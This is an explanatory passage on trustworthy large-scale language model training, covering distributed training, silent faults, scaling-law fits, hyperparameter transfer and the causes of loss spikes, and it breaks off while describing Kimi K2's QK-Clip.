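# Trustworthy large-scale training: the model being scaled and the software and hardware that scale it

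## What a large training run does and where it can go wrong

A large training run is the long computation that produces a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding assistants. The network starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are mostly set at random. Thousands of chips then process trillions of words of text and change the weights a little at a time, until the network predicts text well.

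A large training run consists of a recipe and a training system. The recipe defines the intended training: the network's architecture, the data and their order, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into new weights), the settings and the schedule. The training system is the software and hardware that carry out the recipe. Either can fail while the other is fine. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, has examples of both. Some promising results from small tests did not hold at full size, and the code that split the model's layers across chips had a subtle bug. The team restarted the run after one trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

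Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the US start-up Arcee AI, illustrates the scale of a large training run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia B300 processors. Arcee's technical chief told VentureBeat that this main phase lasted 33 days, which works out to an average of about six million tokens a second. The Decoder put the cost at roughly 20 million dollars, about half the venture capital the company had raised. *The Trinity Manifesto* (Arcee AI) described the run as under way, with release due in January 2026, which places it around the end of 2025. Some runs are larger. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes training across several groups of 8,960 chips each, in more than one datacenter.

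### One step from start to finish

Training repeats one cycle, the step. Trinity Large needed roughly 139,000 of them, one every 20 seconds or so on average.

At the start of a step, software cuts text into tokens, which average about four characters in English, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. It then packs the tokens into sequences of equal length and groups the sequences into a batch. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, put the usual batch at one to ten million tokens. Trinity Large's batches were much larger in the later part of its run, at 16,384 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 134 million tokens per step.

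In the forward pass, the network turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on vectors of the same length. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as a guess at what comes next. The loss scores these guesses:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct next token), summed over the N tokens in the batch.

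The loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It would be 0 for a model that always gave the correct token probability 1, and ln 200,000, or about 12.2, for one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 200,000.

The backward pass computes the gradient, working from the last layer back to the first. The gradient holds one number per weight, which is how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A whole batch rarely fits in memory, so each chip processes its share in portions and adds up the gradients. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, a small GPT-2-type model has a batch of 524,288 tokens, and one processor can hold 32,768 at a time. A single processor therefore makes 16 passes before it changes any weight, while eight processors make two passes each.

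Those eight now hold eight different gradients, but the recipe uses only one. Each process in the job is called a rank and usually has one chip to itself. The ranks combine their gradients through a collective operation, in which many ranks exchange or merge data. The operation used here, all-reduce, adds up the arrays of all ranks and gives every rank the total. The obvious method is for every rank to send its whole gradient to every other rank. The small model's gradient takes 256 megabytes, so each of the eight ranks would send about 1.8 gigabytes. The common ring method cuts the gradient into eight chunks and passes them around a circle twice. On the first trip, each rank adds its own values to the chunk that arrives, until every rank holds one finished chunk. On the second trip, the finished chunks are passed around until every rank has all of them. Each rank sends only 448 megabytes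 this way.

The sum also needs the right divisor. For example, one rank might have 100 tokens that count towards the loss and another 900. If the code averages on each rank and then averages the two results, each token on the first rank counts nine times as much as a token on the second. The program still runs without an error, even though its result doesn't match the formula above.

Finally, the optimizer updates the weights. The simplest optimizer subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Optimizers used in practice, such as AdamW, also keep running averages of past gradients as state that carries over from step to step. Every rank with a full copy of the model applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

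The system saves a checkpoint from time to time so that the run can resume after an interruption. A checkpoint needs the weights, the optimizer's state, and the progress counters (the position in the data, the place in the learning-rate schedule, and the number of steps taken). *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that Amazon uses to validate training, requires the state on every rank after a resume to equal the saved state bit for bit.

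### How the chips divide the work

A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, and training typically needs four to ten times that much memory. No single chip has enough, and training on one would take years even if it did. Engineers therefore split the job across many chips, usually in several ways at once.

*Data parallelism* gives each rank a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The ranks sum their gradients once per step. In the sharded variant, which Trinity Large used in groups of 128, each rank stores only a slice of the model and fetches the rest as needed.

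*Pipeline parallelism* splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, each on a different chip. Each stage passes its output vectors to the next, and gradients pass back through the stages in reverse order. A chip may sit idle while it waits for its neighbour.

*Tensor parallelism* divides the matrix multiplications inside a layer. The partial results must be combined before the computation can continue, typically four times per layer in each forward and backward pass. In the small example, the forward pass requires an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds, so engineers prefer to keep each tensor-parallel group within one machine, where the links are fastest.

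*Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Different processors hold different experts, and the system sends each token's vector to the processors that hold its chosen experts, then sends the results back. Trinity Large has 256 experts per layer, spread over groups of eight processors, and uses four per token.

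Apart from rounding differences, splitting the work across 2,048 chips should produce the same update as running it on a single chip large enough to do it all. But every split adds places where code has to divide a computation and recombine the results correctly. Those places change with the number of chips, so a program that is correct on one machine can be wrong on a hundred.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

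Everything so far describes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text that exists before the run begins. The correct answer to each prediction is the next token in that text.

In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes its own answers to a set of tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Arcee's version, one group of workers generated answers while a separate trainer updated the weights. Fixed checks graded the answers where a task allowed it, for example by testing whether an answer had the required format, and a learned reward model graded the rest. Reinforcement learning has more parts that must stay consistent with one another than pretraining does. The workers and the trainer run different software, and the training data depend on what the model does. Developers also watch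 the reward more than the loss, and the reward is a reliable measure only if the grader scores answers well.

### Two kinds of trust

Trusting the model being scaled means expecting, with good reason, that the recipe will produce the predicted model if it is executed correctly. Trusting the training system means expecting, with good reason, that the system will execute the recipe correctly. Both kinds of trust can be justified even if the model is not safe or useful, since a developer can correctly predict that a model will be mediocre.

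The two fit together in a simple sum. Let P be the predicted result of the run, say its final loss. Let E be the result that a faultless execution of the recipe would give, and O the result the developer actually observes. Then

O − P = (O − E) + (E − P).

Trust in the system concerns the first bracket, and trust in the recipe concerns the second. Nobody observes E at full size, because computing it would require a second training system known to be free of faults, so the developer has only the total. From the total alone, the developer can't tell which bracket caused a bad result, or whether a result looks good only because two errors cancel.

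Trinity Large ran into both kinds of trouble. In the first few attempts, the loss fell as expected and the work was spread about evenly across the experts. Then the router began to use some experts more than others, the less-used ones collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues lowered the learning rate and adjusted how the network normalizes its vectors, but each change helped only for a while. Short of time, they then made six changes at once, including a new rule for balancing the experts, more layers without experts, and a return from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic for much of the computation. The problem went away. It was probably a fault in the recipe, but without separate tests it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the design and how much from the arithmetic.

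Another of the six changes was an extra penalty in the loss, called z-loss, which keeps the network's raw output scores from growing too large. The team chose a weight of 0.0001, but a bug in the training code set it to zero, so the run stabilized with only the other five changes in effect. The largest raw score kept climbing, which led the team to the bug. They then turned the penalty on mid-run at a hundredth of the planned weight, because larger values destabilized the network.

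### Loud and silent failures

Some failures are obvious because the run stops or its numbers become useless. A crash ends the program with an error. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, on a dataset whose longest sequence had 67,877 tokens, the run crashed at its second step because it ran out of memory. Floating-point arithmetic returns a not-a-number value for an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a not-a-number value is also not-a-number, so one such value on one rank can spread through the all-reduce to every copy of the model.

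A hang is harder to notice, because the program keeps running but makes no progress. The first attempt to train the same Qwen model on several machines never completed a step. Every processor looked busy and the log stayed empty while one exchange of data remained unfinished on a single rank. Engineers catch hangs with a timer. Arcee's monitoring raised an alarm if no step finished within three minutes, about the time the run took to complete nine steps on average.

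Loud failures cost money and are routine at large scale. Google saw hardware interruptions several times an hour in the run behind *Gemini 2.5*. But people notice these failures, and the usual remedy is to go back to a checkpoint.

A silent fault, such as the z-loss bug, is a software or hardware error that changes what the system computes without causing a crash or a warning. When a chip causes one by returning a wrong result, engineers call it silent data corruption. Checkpoints help less with silent faults, because the recent ones may already contain the damage and nobody knows how far back to go.

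Whether a fault triggers an error can depend on luck. Wen and colleagues found that one framework's code for loading the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 experts. Because the matrices were square, the swap didn't change their shape, and training went ahead with the wrong weights. If they had not been square, their shapes would no longer have fitted, and a routine check could have stopped the program.

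### Why a falling loss proves neither kind of trust

A steadily falling loss curve, the first thing most people check, is weak evidence that a training run is correct, because an update can reduce the loss even when the gradient is wrong. Let g be the true gradient and h the one the system computed. After a small update with learning rate η, the loss changes by about −η(g·h), where g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, so the loss falls whenever that sum is positive. Suppose a fault zeroes half the entries of the gradient and leaves the rest intact. The sum then consists of the squares of the surviving entries, which cannot be negative, and the loss keeps falling, but more slowly. If a fault multiplies some entries by eight, the sum is still positive. A small step raises the loss only if the error turns the computed gradient more than 90 degrees away from the true one.

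That argument assumes that the code measures the right loss. If it doesn't, training lowers the wrong quantity, and the loss curve plots that quantity. With z-loss at zero, Trinity Large's training minimized a reasonable function, but not the one its designers had chosen. Its report records no loss spikes over the whole run.

The loss can also fall when training starts from a wrongly loaded model. When gpt-oss-20b was loaded with its matrices swapped, training began at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. That is worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The loss then fell, and the run passed *Plumbline*'s whole-run tests, which check whether training is stable but not the value of the loss. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found, 32 were silent like this one.

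A falling loss does not guarantee that the recipe will bring it low enough. In the failed attempts to train Trinity Large, the loss curves looked healthy until the experts collapsed. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a model can also improve on common text while learning little about rarer material that its developers care about.

The value of the loss is much better evidence than its direction, provided there is a number to compare it with. Anyone who knew that gpt-oss-20b should start at 1.48 would have stopped the run as soon as they saw a loss of 17.08. For a released model, developers can easily get the expected number by running the original. When they train a new model at a size they have never trained before, there is no original to run, so they have to estimate the number from smaller models.

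## Predicting the large run from small ones

Developers can usually afford the largest training run only once, so they have to work out its recipe through experiments on much smaller models. They use a scaling law to forecast the loss the large model will reach. To choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, they tune them on a small model and then use a rule to derive the large model's values. This method is called hyperparameter transfer.

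### Scaling laws

The most widely used scaling law gives the final loss L of a model with N weights (also called parameters) after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink as the run grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made this form popular with their 2022 work on the Chinchilla model. The five constants depend on the recipe, so developers have to measure them.

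*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer first trains a few dozen or a few hundred small models with different values of N and D and records the final loss of each. For any guess at the five constants, the formula gives a predicted loss for every run, and a program compares the logarithm of the prediction with the logarithm of the measured loss. The program squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. It then adjusts the constants to make the average error as small as possible. This search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the program repeats it from many starting guesses (4,500 in the original Chinchilla procedure) and keeps the best result.

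The Chinchilla data are historical, but they show how an extrapolation works. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the law to 245 of those runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, a = 0.3473 and b = 0.3672. With these constants, the forecasts for a small and a large model are:

| | 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens |
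|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Data term | 0.354 | 0.074 |
| Predicted loss | 2.529 | 1.973 |

A run's compute, meaning its number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, so the large run takes 4,900 times as much compute as the small one. Most of the large run's predicted loss is the floor. The remaining 0.156 shrinks slowly, roughly as compute to the power −0.178, so lowering the loss by another 1% would take about twice the compute. A forecast error of only 1% can therefore hide the difference between a good recipe and one that wastes half its compute.

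### How much a fit can be trusted

Scaling laws have misled developers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early language models got too little training as a result. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how the weights were counted, how long the learning rate was warmed up and how well the small models were tuned.

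*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, did not reproduce the original Chinchilla fit. It got a data exponent of 0.366 instead of 0.285, and a significantly different floor. With 1,000 times more compute, the original exponents imply that the model should be about 23 times larger, while the refitted ones imply about 35 times.

Even a careful fit to good data may not determine the forecast, because quite different constants can fit the same runs equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of runs and looked for the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits whose error was no larger than that of the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of that spread came from poor optimization,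 since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the true minimum. But better optimization doesn't remove the problem, because on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. The gaps in loss are smaller than these factors suggest, since the curves are so flat at that size, but the gaps in compute still matter because developers pay for compute.

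Their remedy is to report a range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any fit inside each box could have. It discards the boxes that can't contain a near-best fit and takes the highest and lowest forecasts from the rest.

Such a range still assumes that the formula is right. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports fits of two formulas to 117 runs on program code. Their average errors were 1.03% and 0.82%, but one had a floor of about 0.22 and the other had none. Barkeshli and colleagues found that general-purpose regression methods predicted held-out Chinchilla runs better than the five-constant law did. However, the held-out runs were a random fifth of the data and covered the same range of sizes as the rest, so the comparison tested interpolation and provides little evidence about which method would do better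 on a much larger model.

The small runs also have to be well tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, a clear one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Smaller models were harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries the same number of combinations at every size will therefore tend to make the smallest models look worse than they are. The fitted curve is then too steep, and the loss it predicts for the large run is too low.

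A developer can estimate whether the hyperparameter search has gone far enough by comparing the best loss found so far with an estimate of the best achievable loss. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models in each of three settings with random hyperparameters. Near the best values, the loss behaved like a smooth bowl plus normally distributed noise, which makes it possible to estimate the best achievable loss, with a confidence interval, from a few dozen runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* advises caution about forecasting exact losses from tiny models, even after thorough tuning, because small errors compound. It uses such models for questions about direction, such as which of two places for the normalization layers works better as models grow.

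### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A forecast is useful only if the large run uses good settings. In an ordinary setup, the best learning rate changes with the network's width n, the length of the vector it keeps for each token.

A hidden layer of width n computes each output as a sum of n products, each a weight times an input. The weights start out random, so many products cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. Starting with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n keeps the output the same size at every width.

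Updates don't cancel in this way. The gradient for a weight is its input times an error signal at the output, so the sign of each change follows the sign of the corresponding input. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. On similar text, the n changes all push the output in the same direction and shift it by an amount proportional to n × η. In a network 16 times as wide, the same learning rate shifts the output 16 times as far, which may make training unstable. The hidden layers therefore need one-sixteenth of the learning rate.

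Unlike a hidden layer, the embedding does not sum over the width. It is a table in which each token looks up its first vector. Ordinary settings use one learning rate for the whole network, so a rate low enough for wide hidden layers makes the embedding learn too slowly.

The maximal update parametrization, usually written μP, gives each part of the network its own rule. Yang and Hu derived it from the requirement that the vectors inside the network, and the change in them at each step, should keep the same size at every width. For AdamW, making a network 16 times as wide then means:

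| Part of the network | Typical size of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Normalization layers | unchanged | unchanged |

In μP, the output layer starts with smaller weights because the products of those weights and the hidden vectors add up during training instead of cancelling. This happens because the error signal reaches the hidden layers through the output weights, which moves the hidden vectors in the direction of those weights. Some versions get the same effect by multiplying the network's output by a factor that shrinks with width. μP also changes attention, the part of a layer that compares each token with earlier ones. It divides each comparison score by the number of entries in the compared vectors, instead of the usual square root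 of that number.

With these rules, the developer tunes one base learning rate on a narrow model and keeps it for the wide one. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned models of width 128 and reused the learning rate at widths up to 4,096. μP gave a lower loss than ordinary settings for every optimizer they tried. The best learning rate still changed with width for some optimizers, because the theory describes infinitely wide networks and real ones behave differently late in training. They suggest that μP may also need an empirically measured correction when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

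### Which part of the rule does the work

The derivation of μP assumes that the number of training steps and the amount of data stay fixed as the network gets wider, and that updates line up fully with the vectors they act on. None of these assumptions holds in a real run. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated why the method works anyway. They compared μP with a version of the ordinary settings in which every layer's learning rate already falls with width. That version differs from μP in four ways: the learning rate of the embedding, that of the normalization layers, the initial output weights and the scaling of attention. They tested all 16 combinations of these four choices on models from width 128 to 2,048.

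The comparison used three measures for each combination: how predictable its loss was, whether mistakes in the learning rate mattered more or less as the model grew, and the loss it would reach at very large width. Ordinary settings did about as well as μP on the last two measures, but training was unstable near the best learning rate and the prediction error was about three times larger. Raising only the embedding's learning rate made ordinary settings match μP on all three measures. Lowering the embedding's learning rate under μP brought the instability back.

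This makes μP look less mysterious, and a developer might get most of the benefit from one change. However, the study used one dataset, a single random seed per setting, and models of a fixed depth with at most about a billion weights. The changes also interacted. Adding μP's attention rule alone to ordinary settings made transfer more fragile, and so did removing it from μP.

### Depth, batch size and duration

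A large run is usually deeper and longer than the small one as well as wider, and it uses bigger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, combined rules for all of these. For the hidden weights, the learning rate becomes:

η(large) = η(small) × (1/m_N) × m_L^(α−1) × √(m_B/m_D)

Here m_N, m_L, m_B and m_D are the factors by which width, depth, batch size and number of tokens increase. Each layer of a network adds its output to a running vector, so a deeper network makes more additions. The method divides each layer's output by m_L^α, where α is between ½ and 1. With α = 1, the learning rate doesn't depend on depth. If the large model is 4 times as wide and is trained with 4 times the batch size on 16 times as many tokens, its learning rate is then ¼ × √(4/16), or one eighth, of the small model's.

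The learning rate scales with the square root of the batch size to keep two quantities constant. A batch 4 times as large makes the gradient half as noisy, but leaves a quarter as many steps for the same amount of data. Doubling the learning rate restores the product of learning rate and noise. It also restores the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, which measures how far training can move the weights in total.

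Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens, using separate settings for 13 kinds of component. A model of the same size with one well-tuned set of values for all components needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. When they transferred the separate settings, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens, the speed-up fell to about 1.3 times. They don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or larger models benefit less from separate settings.

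Their work also shows how easily a transfer rule can go wrong in code. Engineers test an implementation with a coordinate check, which compares the size of the network's internal vectors across widths early in training. CompleteP, an earlier set of rules, scaled one small AdamW constant incorrectly in the embedding, and this error alone made the check fail.

### HyperP and mixture-of-experts models

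*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) introduced a different approach called HyperP. It uses a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer, that rescales each weight matrix after every update to keep its overall size constant. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, then has almost no effect, so developers have one fewer setting to transfer. The learning rate needs no correction for width, but it is inversely proportional to the square root of depth and to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.32.

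The exponent comes from runs of a model with 208 million weights on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens. It conflicts with the square-root rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. For 16 times as many tokens at the same batch size, their rule divides the learning rate by 4, and HyperP's divides it by about 2.4. A small error in the learning rate has little effect on the loss, which is nearly flat around its minimum. In the HyperP experiments, an error of 4.1% changed the estimated loss by only 0.04%, but the two rules differ by much more than 4.1%. The two teams used different optimizers and schedules, so a developer with a third recipe would have to measure the exponent again.

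The main test searched for the learning rate once, on the smallest model, and transferred it to models with up to 3.8 billion weights. At the largest budget, about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a strong Muon baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match HyperP's loss. A version with the same fixed-size matrices but without HyperP's transfer rules did worse than the baseline, which would have needed only 0.70 times as much compute to match it. These ratios depend on a curve fitted to the baseline's runs, so they share the weaknesses of scaling laws.

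For mixture-of-experts models, the best learning rate hardly changed. It stayed between 0.012 and 0.016 as the total number of experts grew 32-fold with four active per token, and between 0.012 and 0.014 as the number of active experts rose from 2 to 64.

The study also tested whether stability carries over to larger models. In four mixture-of-experts models with 913 million to 13.3 billion total weights, it tracked the size of the raw scores in attention and in the router, the size of both components' outputs, and the share of unusually large values in each. None of the six measures grew with model size, and one router measure peaked at 56 in the smallest model and at 33 in the largest. This is good evidence for that range, but Trinity Large, whose router caused the trouble in its first attempts, is 30 times bigger than the largest of these models.

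### When a good idea seems to fail at scale

Hyperparameter transfer also affects which ideas developers keep. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the Muon optimizer keeps its advantage over AdamW in larger models. One found a steady twofold speed-up in models of up to 1.5 billion weights, while another found that the speed-up shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the learning rates caused the disagreement. They compared AdamW with Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the learning rate and weight decay followed the right scaling rules, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as the others at every size. When both settings stayed constant as the models grew, the advantage over AdamW quickly vanished. A real improvement may therefore disappear at scale because its settings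 were transferred badly.

The right rule can depend on how the training system divides the work. In ordinary data parallelism, the number of ranks shouldn't matter to the recipe as long as the global batch stays the same. Some systems save communication by letting each worker train its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the copies. In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) studied how settings transfer from small runs to large ones in such systems. The best learning rate rose with the square root of each worker's batch size but stayed the same when they added workers, although adding workers also increases the global batch proportionally. With settings carried from 29 million to 823 million weights, their method reached a validation loss 8.1% lower than the baselines did without retuning.

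### Loss is easier to predict than ability

Developers ultimately care about what a model can do, but benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss, partly because a small drop in loss can produce a large rise in score. Suppose a model solves a task only if it gets 20 tokens in a row right. If its chance of getting each one right rises from 90% to 95%, the average loss on those tokens falls by about 0.05, while the success rate triples from 12% to 36%. When all the small models score near zero, their scores give little information about when the score will rise.

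*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how benchmark performance changes with pretraining loss. Simple linear trends fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Some of the other 61% may still be predictable because they follow a different curve, but a developer would have to know which curve before training the large model.

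One alternative to forecasting scores is to compare recipes by their loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. The result gives developers a good reason to prefer the architecture with the lower loss, though they still won't know what score that loss will bring. It doesn't help them choose the data, a large part of any recipe, because it holds only when the data stay fixed.

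### What a small test cannot show

Some properties of a recipe appear only over a long run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 learning-rate schedules and found the best one for each of five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. Training benefits from high rates early and low rates at the end, so a developer who stops a test early and picks the best schedule so far may choose the wrong one for the full run.

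Sequence length similarly limits what these runs can show. Qiu and colleagues trained their larger models on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the HyperP runs used about 4,000. A model trained only on 1,024-token sequences never has to use information from further back, so its loss doesn't show whether the architecture can do so.

Depth is easier to test by itself, because a narrow network can have as many layers as a large one. Qiu and colleagues transferred learning rates from 3 layers to 192 in narrow networks. The combination of full depth, width and duration remains untested. Advantages can also shrink as all three grow together. In the HyperP study, a change to the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.023 in the smallest model. The benefit was equivalent to about 15% of the compute at intermediate sizes and less at larger ones.

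Small tests can also miss rare events because they are short. A HyperP run on 10.4 billion tokens takes about 5,000 steps. If a recipe causes a problem once in 50,000 steps on average, such a test has about a 90% chance of finishing without one. A run as long as Trinity Large's, at 139,000 steps, would have the problem nearly three times on average, even if model size didn't affect the risk.

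## Loss spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training. Usually the loss comes back down within a few steps. If it stays high or keeps rising, the run has diverged, and the developer has to return to a checkpoint or start again. A faulty chip can cause a spike, but so can the training recipe, even when the training system executes it perfectly. Separate tests are needed to tell the two causes apart.

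Engineers need a definition of a spike that still works as the loss falls. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses this score for each step:

z = (loss − recent median loss) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the typical distance of recent losses from their median, and the factor 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation. "Recent" means the last 1% of the run's length. A spike starts when z goes above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

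In the team's largest run, one spike took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and did no harm. In another, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Engineers call the first kind a narrow spike and the second a wide spike. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, a wide spike can lower benchmark results to nearly the level of random guessing.

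### Updates that overshoot

Instability is easiest to see with a single weight w and the loss c·w²/2, where c is the curvature. The gradient is c·w, so an update with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)·w. With ηc = 0.5, w halves at every step. When ηc is greater than 2, each update jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With ηc = 2.5, for example, w becomes −1.5w, and the loss more than doubles at every step.

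In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. This loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature there is w₁² + w₂². At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the curvature is 2, so any learning rate below 1 is stable. At w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the loss is also zero, but the curvature is about 100, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.02. A run can therefore drift towards instability while its loss stays low. Whether the spikes in large runs arise this way is still unknown.

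Optimizers of the Adam family can also overshoot because their running averages lag. For each weight, AdamW keeps an average m of the gradient g and an average v of its square. Leaving out weight decay and small corrections, each step does this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

change in the weight = −η × m/√v

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a common default, m reaches 6.9 after ten steps but √v reaches only 1.4, so the weight moves 4.9 times as far per step as before the jump. With β₂ = 0.95, the value used in all the K2-Horizon runs, √v reaches 6.4 and the weight moves only 1.08 times as far. *K2-V2* (2025), from the same team, lists this kind of lag between v and the gradients among the common causes of spikes. In *COPUS* (2026), a system that changes the batch size during training, spikes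 were most visible right after a batch-size change, when v still reflected the old gradients.

Several remedies limit the size of updates. Warm-up raises the learning rate from almost zero to its peak over the first few thousand steps, because m and v are unreliable when they are estimated from only a few batches. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, warmed up over 4,500 steps. When the team changed the data mix partway through training, they discarded the optimizer's state and warmed up again over 1,000 steps.

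Gradient clipping limits the damage a single batch can do. The code computes the norm of the whole gradient, ‖g‖ = √(Σ gᵢ²), and if the norm exceeds a threshold, multiplies every entry by threshold/‖g‖. With a threshold of 1 and a norm of 4, every entry shrinks to a quarter and the direction stays the same. In the 375-billion-weight run, clipping at 1 affected 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, and the run still had hundreds of spikes. In the much more stable run described in *OPEN-1B* (2026), clipping affected 0.16% of steps after the start. An extra rule skipped five updates whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice.

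The gradient norm is a poor early warning of loss spikes. The K2 team modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step and found that only the norm over the previous ten steps helped predict it. A one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of that norm nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes a chemistry model called MIST, found that a much lower learning rate prevented loss spikes but slowed training and left a higher final loss. Models with fewer than ten layers had no spikes, so tests on a shallow model would not have revealed the problem.

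### Attention scores that grow too large

In attention, each token has a query vector q, which the network compares with the key vectors k of earlier tokens. A layer does this in several parallel heads, each with its own weights. The raw score, or logit, is s = q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

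If an attention head gives two tokens scores of 1 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of 73% and 27%. With scores of 20 and 0, the softmax is saturated, and the second token's weight is about two billionths. The gradient through the softmax is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is either token's weight. This product is 0.20 in the first case and about 0.000000002 in the second, so training can hardly shift the head's attention to the other token. If a later update makes another score the largest, the head's output changes abruptly.

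Scores can grow quickly because two matrices produce them, one for queries and one for keys. If both matrices double, the scores quadruple. Engineers watch the largest score of each head over a batch:

S_max = max (qᵢ·kⱼ)/√d

Query-key normalization limits attention scores by dividing each query and key by its root mean square, √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²). Every vector then has length √d, so no score can exceed √d, or about 11 for vectors with 128 entries, unless the network applies a learned scale afterwards. The method needs the full keys, but some kinds of attention save memory by not storing them.

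### Query-key clipping in Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, has this kind of attention. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test of the Muon optimizer on a 53-billion-weight model, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. The team suspects that Muon makes such growth more likely because its updates are equally strong in all directions, so they more often reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights.

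Their remedy, QK-Clip, changes the weights. After each update it looks at every head's S_max from that step. If S_max is above a threshold τ, the code rescales that head's query and key matrices:

γ = τ/S_max

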